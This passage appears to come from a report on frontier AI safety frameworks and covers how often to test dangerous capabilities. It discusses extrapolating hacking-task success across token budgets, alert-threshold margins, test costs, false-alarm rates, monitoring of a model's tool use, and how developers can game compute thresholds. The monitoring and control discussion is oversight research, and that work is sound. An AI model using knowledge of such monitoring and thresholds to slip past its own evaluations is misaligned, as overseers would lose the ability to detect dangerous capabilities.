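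Few developers would run every task at 2.5 billion tokens, but they can measure success at several smaller budgets and extend the curve. Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of hacking tasks with 1 million tokens, 22% with 10 million and 34% with 100 million. It gains 12 points with each tenfold increase. Going from 100 million to 2.5 billion tokens is a 25-fold increase, or about 1.4 tenfold steps, so extending the trend in a straight line gives a predicted success rate of 51%. If the developer published only the 34%, readers could not tell whether success was still rising or had levelled off.

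A straight-line extrapolation can predict a success rate above 100%, so an S-shaped curve is a better choice near the top. A straight line through GLM-5.2's early progress on "The Last Ones" would have greatly overestimated its progress beyond the point where it stalled. Testers can check their method by fitting the curve to results at smaller budgets and comparing its prediction with the result at the largest budget measured. They can also run a small sample of tasks at the full budget. Until the measured curve flattens, the highest observed score should not count as the model's limit.

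### Adding a safety margin

Google sets an "alert threshold" below each dangerous level to warn that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. The hypothetical hacking test shows how far below the dangerous level this threshold may have to be. Suppose experts judge a 65% success rate at the attacker's budget to be dangerous, new versions of the model gain 20 percentage points a year at a fixed budget, and the next test results are seven months away.

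| Step | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Measured at 100 million tokens | 34% |
| Extended to 2.5 billion tokens | 51% |
| If the curve rises by 16 points per tenfold increase instead of 12 | 56% |
| After seven months of further progress | 68% |

The measured score of 34% is barely half the dangerous level, but the developer cannot rule out that its models will cross that level before its next results. With the central slope of 12 points, the final figure would be 63%, just under the dangerous level. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. By that standard, a 34% score would be enough to start preparing safeguards.

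The margin should also depend on the danger. Google notes that outsiders may put far more effort than its own testers into drawing out a model's abilities, so tests of misuse call for caution. It does not expect other groups to put much more effort than Google into using its models for AI research, so for that danger it can also rely on what it observes inside the company. For a biological attack, practice and materials may matter more than tokens, so a margin based only on token budgets could be far too large or too small.

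### Cost and false alarms

The cost of frequent automated hacking tests is modest compared with the cost of training. At the chip prices assumed earlier, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million. At $85 per 100 million tokens, a test attempt using 2.5 billion tokens costs about $2,100, and ten attempts cost about $21,000. Ten attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost about $1.5 million, so it makes sense to test only a sample of the tasks.

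Tests with people are much harder to repeat. The Frontier Model Forum describes a way to test whether a model helps novices carry out part of a biological attack. In a simulation, some novices use the model and others work without it, and researchers compare how well the two groups do. Experts need a long time to design and run such a study. Setting short deadlines is also risky, because Anthropic's three-month schedule encouraged hurried tests that could miss what a model could do.

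The usual answer is to test in stages. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, describes OpenAI's plan to run scalable evaluations often and rigorous "Deep Dives" less often. The Frontier Model Forum suggests starting with part of a benchmark and running the rest if a model scores close to a concerning level. Developers behind the frontier could test even less. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for such companies, starts with simple benchmarks and deliberately low limits, then uses scaling laws to forecast how much training compute would take a model past those limits. Staged testing works only if the initial tests detect the change, and OpenAI's long-running model shows that they may not.

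False alarms are unavoidable because capability scores are noisy. On Epoch AI's index, the 90% ranges for the recent record-setting models discussed earlier are three to six points wide, and some older models have much wider ranges, such as about 10 points for Claude 2. If two models each have a range of 4.5 points and their errors are independent, a model that has really improved by 2 points has about a 6% chance of appearing to improve by at least 5 and setting off a 5-point trigger. A model that has really improved by 7 points has about a 15% chance of being missed. Lowering the trigger to 4 points raises the chance of a false alarm to about 15% and reduces the chance of a miss to about 6%, which is worthwhile if an alarm leads only to more tests.

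Index scores may be noisier for frontier models. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of how Anthropic uses the index, notes that most benchmarks were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain. A trigger based on the index therefore needs a steady supply of harder benchmarks.

The trade-off becomes worse if every alarm stops development. OpenAI reports that tightening its research environments after the Hugging Face incident brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers. Companies that face such burdens after a false alarm will want fewer alarms. This is a reason for the first alarm to require only further tests, and for restrictions to follow as the evidence grows. But some precautions have to start before the evidence is conclusive. OpenAI extended its monitoring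 to all use of Astra with tools as soon as it suspected that the model had reached the Critical level, which later tests confirmed.

Repeated false alarms also tempt a developer to raise its alert thresholds. Google's framework allows the company to move a threshold if the model remains far from the dangerous level and the risk is acceptable. That is reasonable when the original threshold was too low, but it could also let the company keep postponing a response as models improve.

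Fixed thresholds limit this kind of discretion, but developers can game them. In response to OpenAI's first framework, Mowshowitz warned that a company can treat safety requirements as boxes to check and satisfy them while removing their value. If a test were required at 4 times the previous effective compute, a developer could stop a training run at 3.9 times, or split one large upgrade into several small ones. Measuring every change from the last full test would prevent the splitting. An outside auditor with the authority to order a test early would help with runs that stop just short of the threshold, and could also challenge a company's view that its new model is not "significantly" more capable.
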